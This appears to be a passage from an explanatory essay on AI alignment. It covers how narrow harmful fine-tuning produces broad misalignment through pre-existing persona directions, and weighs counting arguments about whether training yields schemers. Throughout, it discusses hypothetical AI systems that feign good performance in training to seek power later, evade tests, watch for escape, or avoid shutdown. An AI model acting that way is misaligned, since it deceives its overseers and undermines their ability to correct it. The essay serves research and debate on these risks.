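Schreiber and Goldstein attribute the difference to the overlap between reckless medical advice and their test's questions about harm and safety. This overlap also helps explain why Zhang and colleagues, who trained mostly on bad advice, usually saw misalignment rise steadily as the training loss fell, with no clear stage at which the model had learned only the narrow task.

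An early-stopped model is not quite the narrow solution that Soligo and colleagues were concerned with, because further training would still lower its loss. "Safe" here means only that 720 answers per model showed no statistically significant difference from the control, so a small effect could remain. On code, as in modular addition, the narrower solution comes first and longer training replaces it with a more general one. People want the general solution in modular addition but want to avoid it in the code case.

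### How pre-training changes the selection

CoinRun agents learn from nothing but the game, whereas a language model has already learned a great deal before fine-tuning begins. A linear example shows how this can decide which solution wins. Suppose that two internal signals are active whenever a model writes code. One has strength 3 and is active on every topic. The other has strength 1 and is active only on code. Fine-tuning has to raise a "harmfulness" score by 10 on code, and it can change only the weight that each signal has in the score. If g is the change for the general signal and n the change for the narrow one, every solution satisfies

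3g + n = 10

The purely narrow solution, g = 0 and n = 10, has a length of 10. Gradient descent instead ends at the smallest change, g = 3 and n = 1, which has a length of 3.16. On an unrelated topic, where only the general signal is active, this change raises the score by 3 × 3 = 9.

If pre-training had instead produced a general signal of strength 1 and a narrow one of strength 3, the same data and procedure would give g = 1 and n = 3, and the score on other topics would rise by only 1. With the original strengths, adding examples from other topics on which the score must not change could still produce the narrow solution. Only g = 0 fits those examples, just as moving the coin in a few training levels counts against always going right.

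Real language models are not linear, but Wang and colleagues found something like the strong general signal in GPT-4o. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a network's internal activity into many components, each active only occasionally. They trained it on text from GPT-4o's pre-training data. One of its 2.1 million components, which they call the "toxic persona", is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding this component to the original GPT-4o's activity caused misaligned answers, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models' activity suppressed them.

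Their explanation is that pre-training teaches the model to imitate many kinds of character. Strengthening a harmful one lowers the loss by making the bad answers in the fine-tuning data more probable, but it also makes the model act like that character on other topics. The model's earlier safety training seems to matter less. A version of GPT-4o without it became about as misaligned after the same fine-tuning, although in the reinforcement learning experiments the effect was stronger in models without safety training.

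Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, looked for such a structure before any harmful fine-tuning. Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct processed the same responses twice, once after a description of a reckless speaker and once after that of a careful one. The difference in internal activity pointed in similar directions for four unrelated topics. When Nadaf removed these directions from the model's activity throughout fine-tuning, the share of misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero. Removing the same number of random directions changed nothing. Adding the directions to the original model made up to 45.4% of its answers misaligned.

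This is good evidence that the structure exists before fine-tuning and that broad misalignment depends on it, at least in this one model. It does not show that fine-tuning finds the narrow solution when the general one is unavailable, because removing the structure also eliminated the narrow behaviour the model was supposed to learn. Nadaf also started from an instruction-trained model, so the structure could have formed during pre-training or afterwards.

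Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, measured how far each of 822 test prompts lay from the fine-tuning prompts in the model's internal activity before fine-tuning. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, prompts that lay farther away drew less harmful answers after fine-tuning, with an average rank correlation of −0.73. Distance had no such effect when they instead prompted a model to play an evil character. They take this as evidence against the idea that fine-tuning switches the whole model to an evil character. On this account, the difference between "narrow" and "general" harm is a matter of degree, and the model's representations before fine-tuning largely determine how far the harm spreads.

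The correlation is probably somewhat inflated, because Li and colleagues averaged the scores over groups of up to 20 prompts and reported the layer that gave the best result. Their finding is also compatible with a component like the toxic persona, if that component becomes more active on prompts close to the training data. But they found no single direction of misalignment common to all datasets. In Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct, the directions for medical and financial advice were similar, with a cosine of 0.77, while those for medical advice and insecure code were unrelated, at −0.04. Removing the insecure-code direction from the model trained on medical advice even made it more misaligned.

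The form of the training data mattered as well as its content. Li and colleagues rewrote bad medical advice as code, so that a question about donating blood became a function to complete, and rewrote insecure code as programming advice. The code versions caused less misalignment than advice versions with the same content in every model and dataset they tested, by 52.5% on average. Most of the test questions are ordinary conversational requests, which the model already represents as more similar to requests for advice than to code.

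## Counting arguments about the goals of AI systems

Researchers could distinguish two behaviours of an agent or a language model by building inputs on which the behaviours differed. Nobody can yet do this for the goals of future AI systems, so people have often argued instead from how many goals would fit the training.

The usual worry is scheming, in which a model understands that people are training it and performs well in order to gain power later, in service of some further goal. *Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) gives a probability of about 25% that a goal-directed model of somewhat more than human ability, trained with ordinary methods on long and varied real-world tasks, would perform well in substantial part for this reason. A good part of that estimate rests on a counting argument.

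### From many goals to a probable schemer

Suppose that training rewards a model for collecting gold coins during an episode, roughly the period over which training pushes the model to do well. Carlsmith distinguishes four kinds of model that could score highly:

- one that wants gold coins
- one that wants something closely tied to them, such as round gold things
- one that wants the reward itself
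- a schemer, which wants something beyond the episode, such as as many paperclips as possible over all time, and collects coins because a good score helps it get there

What he calls the strict counting argument then runs as follows.

1. A model that is not a schemer needs a fairly specific goal to get high reward.
2. A schemer can have almost any long-term goal, provided that scheming is a good way to pursue it.
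3. So among the models that get high reward, there are "more" schemers than non-schemers.
4. Other things equal, training will therefore probably produce a schemer.

The proviso in premise 2 is a large assumption, since training might go on changing a schemer's goal however well it performs. But even if we grant the first three steps, the fourth doesn't follow without another premise:

3a. Training is about equally likely to select any one of the individual models that get high reward.

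Carlsmith spells out this premise and doubts it. He notes that the space of goals seems infinite, so "more" has to refer to some measure, and that training may favor one kind of model as a whole. Similarly, even if Bob's town has ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one, we can't say where he ate without knowing what he likes.

Carlsmith also gives a numerical example of how selection can outweigh a count. Suppose there are 2^100 schemer-like goals for every non-schemer goal that gets high reward. If one step of gradient descent can halve the possibilities, 100 steps are enough to offset this ratio, and a large training run may take more than a million steps. However, the loss selects against schemers only if they do worse. If schemers and non-schemers get exactly the same reward, the choice between them depends on the implicit bias and the starting point. He expects schemers to do slightly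 worse, because they must spend effort working out why they should play along and watching for a chance to escape.

He finds a weaker version persuasive, which he calls the hazy counting argument and admits is unprincipled. He argues that there seem to be "lots of ways" for a model to become a schemer and still get high reward, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless there is a strong reason to think that training avoids them all. The number of goals still matters in this version. For example, he gives little weight to the possibility that a model plays along because it wants the laboratory's staff to get a raise, since so few goals would lead it to do so.

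### A goal drawn from those compatible with training

Krakovna and Kramár (2023) used a similar method in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* to study whether a trained agent would avoid shutdown. They assume that the agent learns a goal, in the form of internal representations of outcomes it favours or disfavours. They treat this goal as a uniform draw from the training-compatible goal set, which contains every reward function that agrees with the rewards seen in training.

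Turner and others had proved that most reward functions give an optimal agent an incentive to keep its options open. Krakovna and Kramár apply that reasoning to trained agents by proving that one can change a goal to favour avoiding shutdown without altering any reward in the training data. In a simplified case, an agent can accept shutdown or go on to one of nine other outcomes, and none of the ten occurred in training. If the learned goal gives each outcome an independent random value, shutdown is the best of the ten with probability 1/10.

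This treats the values of new outcomes much as the unbiased learner treats unseen rows of the 128-row table. A real network may instead value a new outcome by its resemblance to familiar ones, and then the ten values are not independent. *The Veto Variable* (2026) describes the result as analytic, not experimental, and leaves open whether trained frontier systems represent shutdown as a cost. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) argues more broadly that a theorem that relies on substantial assumptions about an agent's final goals gives only limited support to the claim that power is useful for a wide range of goals.

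### The overfitting parody

In 2024 AI Optimists published a reply to Carlsmith by Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope. They replaced "schemer" with "network that overfits", meaning one that fits the training data and fails on new data:

1. A network that generalises must compute a fairly specific function.
2. A network that overfits can do almost anything on new inputs.
3. So "more" of the networks that fit the training data overfit.
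4. Other things equal, training will therefore probably produce a network that overfits.

Belrose and Pope's example is a network that learned to add two numbers, each below 10,000, from 992 training problems. There are 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible answers, so about 10^430,096,561 functions fit the training set. They report that the share of these functions that get more than half of the other problems right was too small for their software to compute, but a calculation with logarithms puts it at about 1 in 10^185,000,000. Trained networks nevertheless generalise. The parody also implies that larger networks should do worse, since they can express more bad functions, but wider networks usually do better when the starting weights and step sizes suit their width. Researchers have produced bad solutions with poisoned training, so one can't object that such solutions don't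 exist.

The parody works because its first three steps are true, as the arithmetic of the 128-row table shows on a small scale. The error must be in the assumption corresponding to 3a, so training does not choose evenly among the functions that fit. Anyone who defends the argument about schemers has to explain why this assumption should hold for goals when it fails so badly for functions.

Belrose and Pope apply the parody to the hazy argument as well. There are lots of ways to overfit, and many researchers once expected large networks to do so for this reason. But the hazy argument's conclusion is only that a possibility deserves substantial weight before we know what training tends to produce. Someone could have given overfitting that weight and later accepted that it turned out to be rare.

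### Ways to divide the possibilities

Belrose and Pope trace the error in counting arguments to the principle of indifference, the rule that possibilities should get equal probability when we have no reason to favour any of them. The rule gives different answers depending on how we divide the possibilities. Dividing them into "it happens" and "it doesn't" gives every event a probability of 50%. The rule gives the right answer for the faces of a die only because people make dice so that each face comes up equally often. If we divide the outcomes by the die's orientation in space instead, the rule predicts that it will often come to rest on a corner.

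*Counting Arguments in AI Safety*, a post of May 2026, uses Bertrand's paradox as an example. The problem is to find the probability that a random chord of a circle, a straight line between two points on it, is longer than the side of an equilateral triangle whose corners lie on the circle. The probability is 1/3 if we pick the chord's two end points at random, 1/2 if we pick a random radius and then a random point on it for the chord to cross at right angles, and 1/4 if we pick the chord's midpoint at random inside the circle. "Random chord" therefore has no definite meaning until someone says how the chord is chosen.

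For AI systems, the architecture, the starting weights, the data and the training algorithm specify the process. A given training procedure therefore has a well-defined probability of producing a schemer, even though nobody can calculate it. The paradox shows that a list of possible goals can't replace knowledge of that procedure.

To save the principle of indifference, the philosopher Michael Huemer proposes that if X explains Y, we should apply the principle only to X. It might then apply to goals if an AI system had a separate "goal slot" and a general engine that pursued whatever the slot contained, since the goal would explain the system's behaviour. Belrose and Pope think such a design is unlikely, because training a whole network for its tasks usually works better than keeping a general engine ready for goals it will never have. In their view, a goal is a description of patterns in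 behaviour, so the behaviour explains the goal.

Carlsmith isn't convinced. When someone buys a ticket to New York because he wants to go there, his explicit goal explains the purchase. If AI systems plan as people do, their goals may explain their behaviour in the same way. But even a real goal slot would not establish 3a, because training could be more likely to fill it with some goals than with others.

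Belrose and Pope also argue that a system only needs to behave well in every situation it is likely to meet, whatever its "true" goal. In their example, a frog that snaps at flies and one that snaps at small black dots behave the same where the dots are flies. A commenter replied with the example of human fertility, which has fallen to 0.78 children per woman in South Korea. Evolution produced drives that led to children in past conditions but lead to fewer now that people have contraception and other things to do. CoinRun agents showed a similar failure when the coin was in a new place.

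### Weights instead of functions

Alex Turner, who proved some of the power-seeking theorems, wrote his own, narrower version of the objection after reading a draft of Belrose and Pope's essay. He points out that the argument about schemers and the parody both rely on counting functions, even though many weight settings can compute the same function. Repairing the argument would require estimating what volume of weight space leads to scheming, accounting for the architecture's symmetries. Turner thinks this is much harder than counting functions, and that until someone does it, the argument gives practically no evidence that ordinary training produces schemers.

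Belrose rejects indifference reasoning in general, including over weights. She does not consider an argument that uses the actual distribution of starting weights to be a counting argument, though this is partly a matter of terminology. In practice, the argument depends on whether random weights resemble trained ones closely enough, and the results of the earlier experiments were mixed.

### Whether the prior was reasonable

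Carlsmith replies to the parody that assigning a high probability to overfitting may have been reasonable before anyone had trained large networks. Overfitting turned out not to be the norm, but he argues that this need not settle the question of schemers. In his illustration, Bob's town has 1,000 Chinese restaurants, 100 Mexican ones and one Indian one, along with 1,000 cinemas, 100 golf courses and one escape room. If we learn that Bob played golf last week, Carlsmith doesn't think we should become much less confident that he ate Chinese food.

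One round of golf is weak evidence, though, whereas networks have generalised on a great many tasks. If Bob regularly ignored the number of venues, we should stop using that number to guess where he eats. The probability of a Chinese meal would then fall from 91%, based on an even choice among the 1,101 restaurants, to 33%, based on an even choice among the three cuisines, which is still far from zero. The 33% also relies on indifference, and dividing the options differently would give another number.

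Carlsmith also asks what should replace such reasoning. If one of the 1,000 people in a town is a murderer and we know nothing else, most of us would give each person a probability of about 1 in 1,000, even though no lottery chose the murderer. Belrose and Pope do not give a general account of when it is reasonable to spread probability in this way.

A more direct objection would be that generalisation shows training has a bias that also works against schemers. Carlsmith accepts that this could be strong evidence against scheming and asks what the bias is. A bias towards models that behave alike on old and new data doesn't obviously exclude a schemer, which pursues the same goal on both. A bias towards simple models might even favour schemers, if almost any simple goal can motivate scheming.

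### Counting algorithms by their length

Evan Hubinger, whom Carlsmith cites for an earlier version of the argument, agrees that counting functions is a mistake. He says one should count the algorithms that compute them, weighted by how strongly training favours each one. He gives the example of a set of points on a line. Many different programs produce the line, even though there may seem to be only one way to learn it and a huge number of ways to memorise the points. Adding any amount of useless code to the shortest of these programs gives still more.

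If coin tosses set each bit on a long tape, a program that needs L bits takes up a share of 2^−L of all tapes, because it fixes those bits and leaves the rest free. Similarly, a small network inside a big one takes up a large volume of the big network's weight space, because the weights it doesn't use are free to vary.

The 128-row table shows why this measure predicts generalisation. If a 20-bit rule produces the correct table, its share is 2^−20. A program that stores a table needs about 128 bits, so its share is about 2^−128. Together, the 2^64 tables that fit the 64 training rows have a share of about 2^64 × 2^−128 = 2^−64. The rule's share is 2^44 (about 18 trillion) times as large, so the overfitting parody does not refute a counting argument that uses this measure.

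A commenter on AI Optimists applied the same idea to goals. "The goal is" is a shorter string than "The goal is helpfulness", and if the rest of the tape is random, whatever comes next becomes the goal. To see what this implies, suppose that it takes b bits to specify a goal that earns high reward without scheming. A schemer can leave those bits free, but needs s extra bits for the machinery that turns an arbitrary goal into good behaviour during training. If nearly every random goal would motivate scheming, the odds are

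schemers : non-schemers = 2^−s : 2^−b

In a rough calculation, Carlsmith suggests that b is 50, because a model with 2^50 concepts can assign each of them a different string of 50 bits, so pointing to a concept of average length takes at most 50 bits. Schemers are then favoured by a factor of about 1,000 if s is 40, and non-schemers by the same factor if s is 60. Nobody knows s that precisely. The commenter argues that s is small for a powerful AI system, because such a system already needs the ability to plan and deceive for other reasons.

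Carlsmith draws nearly the opposite conclusion from the same 50 bits. At one weight per bit, they are one twenty-billionth of a model with a trillion weights, so saving them would barely improve its performance. Even if representing a concept like honesty took a millionth of the weights, he expects that scheming would use a larger share of the model's resources. A schemer that spends 10 of its 10,000 processing steps on deciding to play along uses 0.1% of its computation. He calls this a toy calculation, and nobody knows how to convert weights into computation to compare the two. Still, the example shows that the effect of the 50 bits depends heavily on the measure, since they make a difference of a factor of 2^50, about 10^15, under the random tape and almost no difference if training selects only for reward.

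Belrose and Turner object that neural networks are not random programs on a tape. Hubinger replies that he used the tape only to show the error in counting functions, and that he would prefer the measure closest to deep learning that we can still reason about. He accepts Gaussian processes, the infinite-width description of random networks, as an example. But he says it is hard to draw conclusions about deception from such low-level measures, and that we don't understand weight space well enough to count in it effectively. Belrose answers that the claim that more weight settings lead to scheming is then empirical and could easily be false. Neither side gave a calculation for an actual network in the exchange.

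Belrose and Pope also parody the argument from simplicity. In the parody, an overfitting network could compute something as simple as a constant outside the training set, so a preference for simplicity should favour overfitting. This parody is weaker, because a program that gives correct answers on the training inputs and a constant everywhere else has to recognise which inputs were in the training set, and that usually takes more bits than applying the rule throughout.

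### Whether people engineered overfitting away

Another reply is that networks generalise today because people spent decades looking for methods that make them do so, and early attempts often failed. On this view, scheming should be compared with generalisation before those methods existed, since nobody has yet found methods that prevent scheming.

The experiments support this only in part. The image network that Zhang, Bengio and colleagues tested generalised almost as well without the usual methods for preventing overfitting, and Peleg and Hein's guessed networks did far better than chance with no training. So those methods explain only a small part of the result. The choice of architecture may explain more, because researchers kept the architectures that worked, and Teney and colleagues showed that other designs favour complex functions.

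Belrose and Pope claimed that deep learning is biased toward networks that generalise the way people want. A commenter objected that the bias can't depend on what people want. But people have learned to predict the bias to some extent, and when a network generalises badly, they change the data and try again. In CoinRun, for example, moving the coin in a few training levels largely solved the problem.

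Both replies depend on feedback. Researchers could select against overfitting because a held-out test set reveals it. A schemer, by definition, performs well on tests it recognises as tests, so the same trial and error could select schemers that hide better. Interpretability tools, which examine a network's internal activity, might provide the missing feedback, but whether they can has to be shown separately.

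### Many drives that fit the training

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares brought the argument to a much wider audience with their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. On the book's website, they argue that an AI system would pursue things other than what it was trained to pursue because there are many ways to perform well in training. An AI system trained to paint a barn red might come to prefer smooth, regular arm movements, approving looks from its owner or bright colours, and would most likely end up with many such preferences. Unlike Carlsmith's argument, this one doesn't require the system to be scheming during training. It only requires that these preferences lead to behaviour other than what was intended later, when the system has more options.

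In a later discussion of AI Optimists' essay, a critic objected that the counting argument would also predict that image classifiers and speech synthesisers fail, since many functions perform well on their training data too. Yet these systems work, and language models fine-tuned on English instructions even follow instructions in other languages. A defender replied that the possible generalisations should be weighted by how strongly networks are biased towards them, and that the unwanted ones still dominate on any reasonable weighting.

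The critic then asked what the counting contributes once we have the weights. Suppose a biased coin lands heads 600 times in 1,000 tosses. Almost every possible value for its bias is wrong, but we can still be confident that the true value is within about 0.03 of 0.6. The defender answered that some measure is always necessary, and that the claim is about all the measures that seem reasonable. This is a stronger claim than Yudkowsky and Soares' short answer, and nobody in the discussion offered a calculation to support it.

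A commenter on *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* tried to support the counting argument by imagining every possible setting of a gigantic transformer's weights. Some settings yield a superintelligent system, but a vanishingly small share of those systems are friendly. To make friendly systems common, one would have to build very specific information into the distribution over settings. The post's author replied that among the DNA sequences that could produce an organism at least as intelligent as a mouse, very few produce one with legs, yet evolution produced legs repeatedly. If a selection process favours a property strongly enough, the property's rarity among the possibilities hardly matters.

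Training also builds a lot of specific information into the distribution. According to *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, the book's argument starts from the premise that current methods produce a complex tangle of strange, alien drives. The essay questions this premise because models are pre-trained on a vast amount of human writing, which may give them many fairly human-like representations. The work on emergent misalignment supports the idea that such representations help determine what later training selects. It also gives a reason for caution, because one of the human characters GPT-4o had learned to imitate was malicious.

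AI 2027's *AI Goals Forecast* is more cautious about inferring probability from the number of goals. It puts the vast majority of possible goals in the category "other", but notes that for most specific goals in it, it is hard to tell a plausible story of why an AI system would develop them. Training may favour more salient candidates, such as the intended goals or close substitutes for them. This reasoning starts with categories, as with Bob's cuisines, so the huge number of goals in one category doesn't automatically make it the most probable.

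In *Counting Arguments and AI*, SE Gyges compares such arguments with a creationist one. Creationists count the possible sequences of a protein, point out that almost none of them work, and conclude that evolution could not have found those that do. They mistakenly treat a selection process as a random draw. The comparison works well against premise 3a, but it does less to show that training gives people what they want, because natural selection also favours parasites.

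### What a valid counting argument would need

Let B be the set of solutions that fit the training data but lack the property P in question, and let μ(B) be their share under some measure μ. Suppose we can show that training is at most r times as likely to end in B as a random draw under μ. Then

probability that training ends in B ≤ r × μ(B)

If r × μ(B) is far below 1, the counting argument is valid, and the trained system will probably have property P. Premise 3a amounts to claiming that r is about 1. A weaker bound would often be enough, because one count can be vastly larger than the other. If there were 2^100 schemers for every non-schemer, the argument would still hold with r as high as 10^28.

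If every function counts equally, however, r can be enormous. In the experiment on odd and even digits by Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues, SGD regularly found functions of a kind that made up about 1 in 10^25 of those that fit the data, so r was roughly 10^25. With 200 test images instead of 100, the exponent would roughly double, so there is no general limit on r that could be applied to goals.

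r can be much smaller when the measure is volume in weight space. In the same experiment, SGD and the approximate posterior largely agreed, but they agreed much less when some of the labels were random. Algorithms for the binary perceptron also find solutions that random draws practically never give. A small r on one task therefore doesn't guarantee a small r on another.

| Form of the argument | What it counts | Measure | Evidence that training follows the measure |
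|---|---|---|---|
| Strict argument set out by Carlsmith | Goals that earn high reward | One vote per goal | None, and the same rule fails for functions |
| Hazy argument of Carlsmith | "Ways" to become a schemer | Unspecified | None; it relies on our ignorance of what training prefers |
| Krakovna and Kramár | Reward functions compatible with training | Uniform | Assumed |
| Hubinger | Algorithms | Greater weight for shorter ones, or another bias close to that of training | Indirect, since many random networks favour functions with short descriptions |
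| Turner's suggested repair | Weight settings | Volume | Good on some tasks and poor on others |
| Yudkowsky and Soares | Drives that fit the training | Unspecified | None in the short answer |

Turner's version would be the easiest to test, but nobody has estimated the quantity it depends on, which is the share of the volume that schemers fill. Researchers would have to sample networks that fit the training data and decide which of them are schemers, and they can't tell that from the networks' behaviour in training. Measuring the volume around one deliberately built schemer would not be enough, because the argument concerns all schemers together.

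Instead of counting, one could train many models on data that fit both kinds of goal, as McCoy and colleagues did with 100 runs of BERT. The share of runs that ended in each behaviour would directly measure what training selects. The result would be hard to extend from small models to much more capable ones.

### If the argument fails

The conclusion of an invalid counting argument can still be true. The overfitting parody shows that one cannot infer from the number of schemer-like goals that a model will probably be a schemer, but it does not show that training avoids schemers. Turner says he is not arguing that alignment is easy. *Thoughts on likelihood of existential risks* similarly describes arguments for AI catastrophe in general as unfalsifiable and short on empirical evidence, but says this does not make them wrong.

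Belrose and Pope go further and put the probability that scheming emerges spontaneously at "perhaps 0.1% or less". Rejecting indifference removes an argument for a high probability, but justifying such a low one takes evidence that training disfavours schemers. They briefly give three reasons to think it does. Deep networks behave like collections of shallower ones, which would struggle with long chains of if-then reasoning. Networks also favour functions whose outputs change little when the inputs change, whereas a schemer has to change its behaviour sharply in response to a subtle cue. Finally, comparable learning systems, such as the language areas of the brain, don't scheme.

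These reasons are some evidence, but they don't support a figure that precise. A model that writes out its reasoning can build a long argument over many steps, even if each step is shallow. The preference for smooth functions is well documented in simple settings, such as random ReLU networks on points in a plane, but in a language model, a cue that looks subtle in the text may correspond to a large difference in internal activity. The language areas of the brain are only part of a person, and whole people do sometimes deceive their evaluators.

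Carlsmith also gives two arguments for scheming that follow the path of training instead of comparing finished models. In the first, a model acquires an ambitious long-term goal early on because that goal happens to correlate with good performance. Once the model understands that it is in training, the goal gives it a reason to do what training rewards. In the second, the model understands its situation while its goal still falls short of the highest reward, and the easiest way for gradient descent to raise the reward is to turn it into a schemer. Having many possible schemer-like goals makes it more likely that one is close to the model's current goal. One objection is that gradient descent needs each small change to improve performance, and a partial change toward scheming may not. Early training may also have left the model closer to a goal that earns high reward without scheming.

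The 25% and 0.1% estimates also refer to somewhat different systems. Carlsmith's estimate assumes a goal-directed model that understands its situation and has been trained on long real-world tasks. Belrose and Pope consider scheming that appears spontaneously. Turner limits his claim to pre-training followed by light fine-tuning, and excludes systems that developers deliberately train to pursue goals autonomously.
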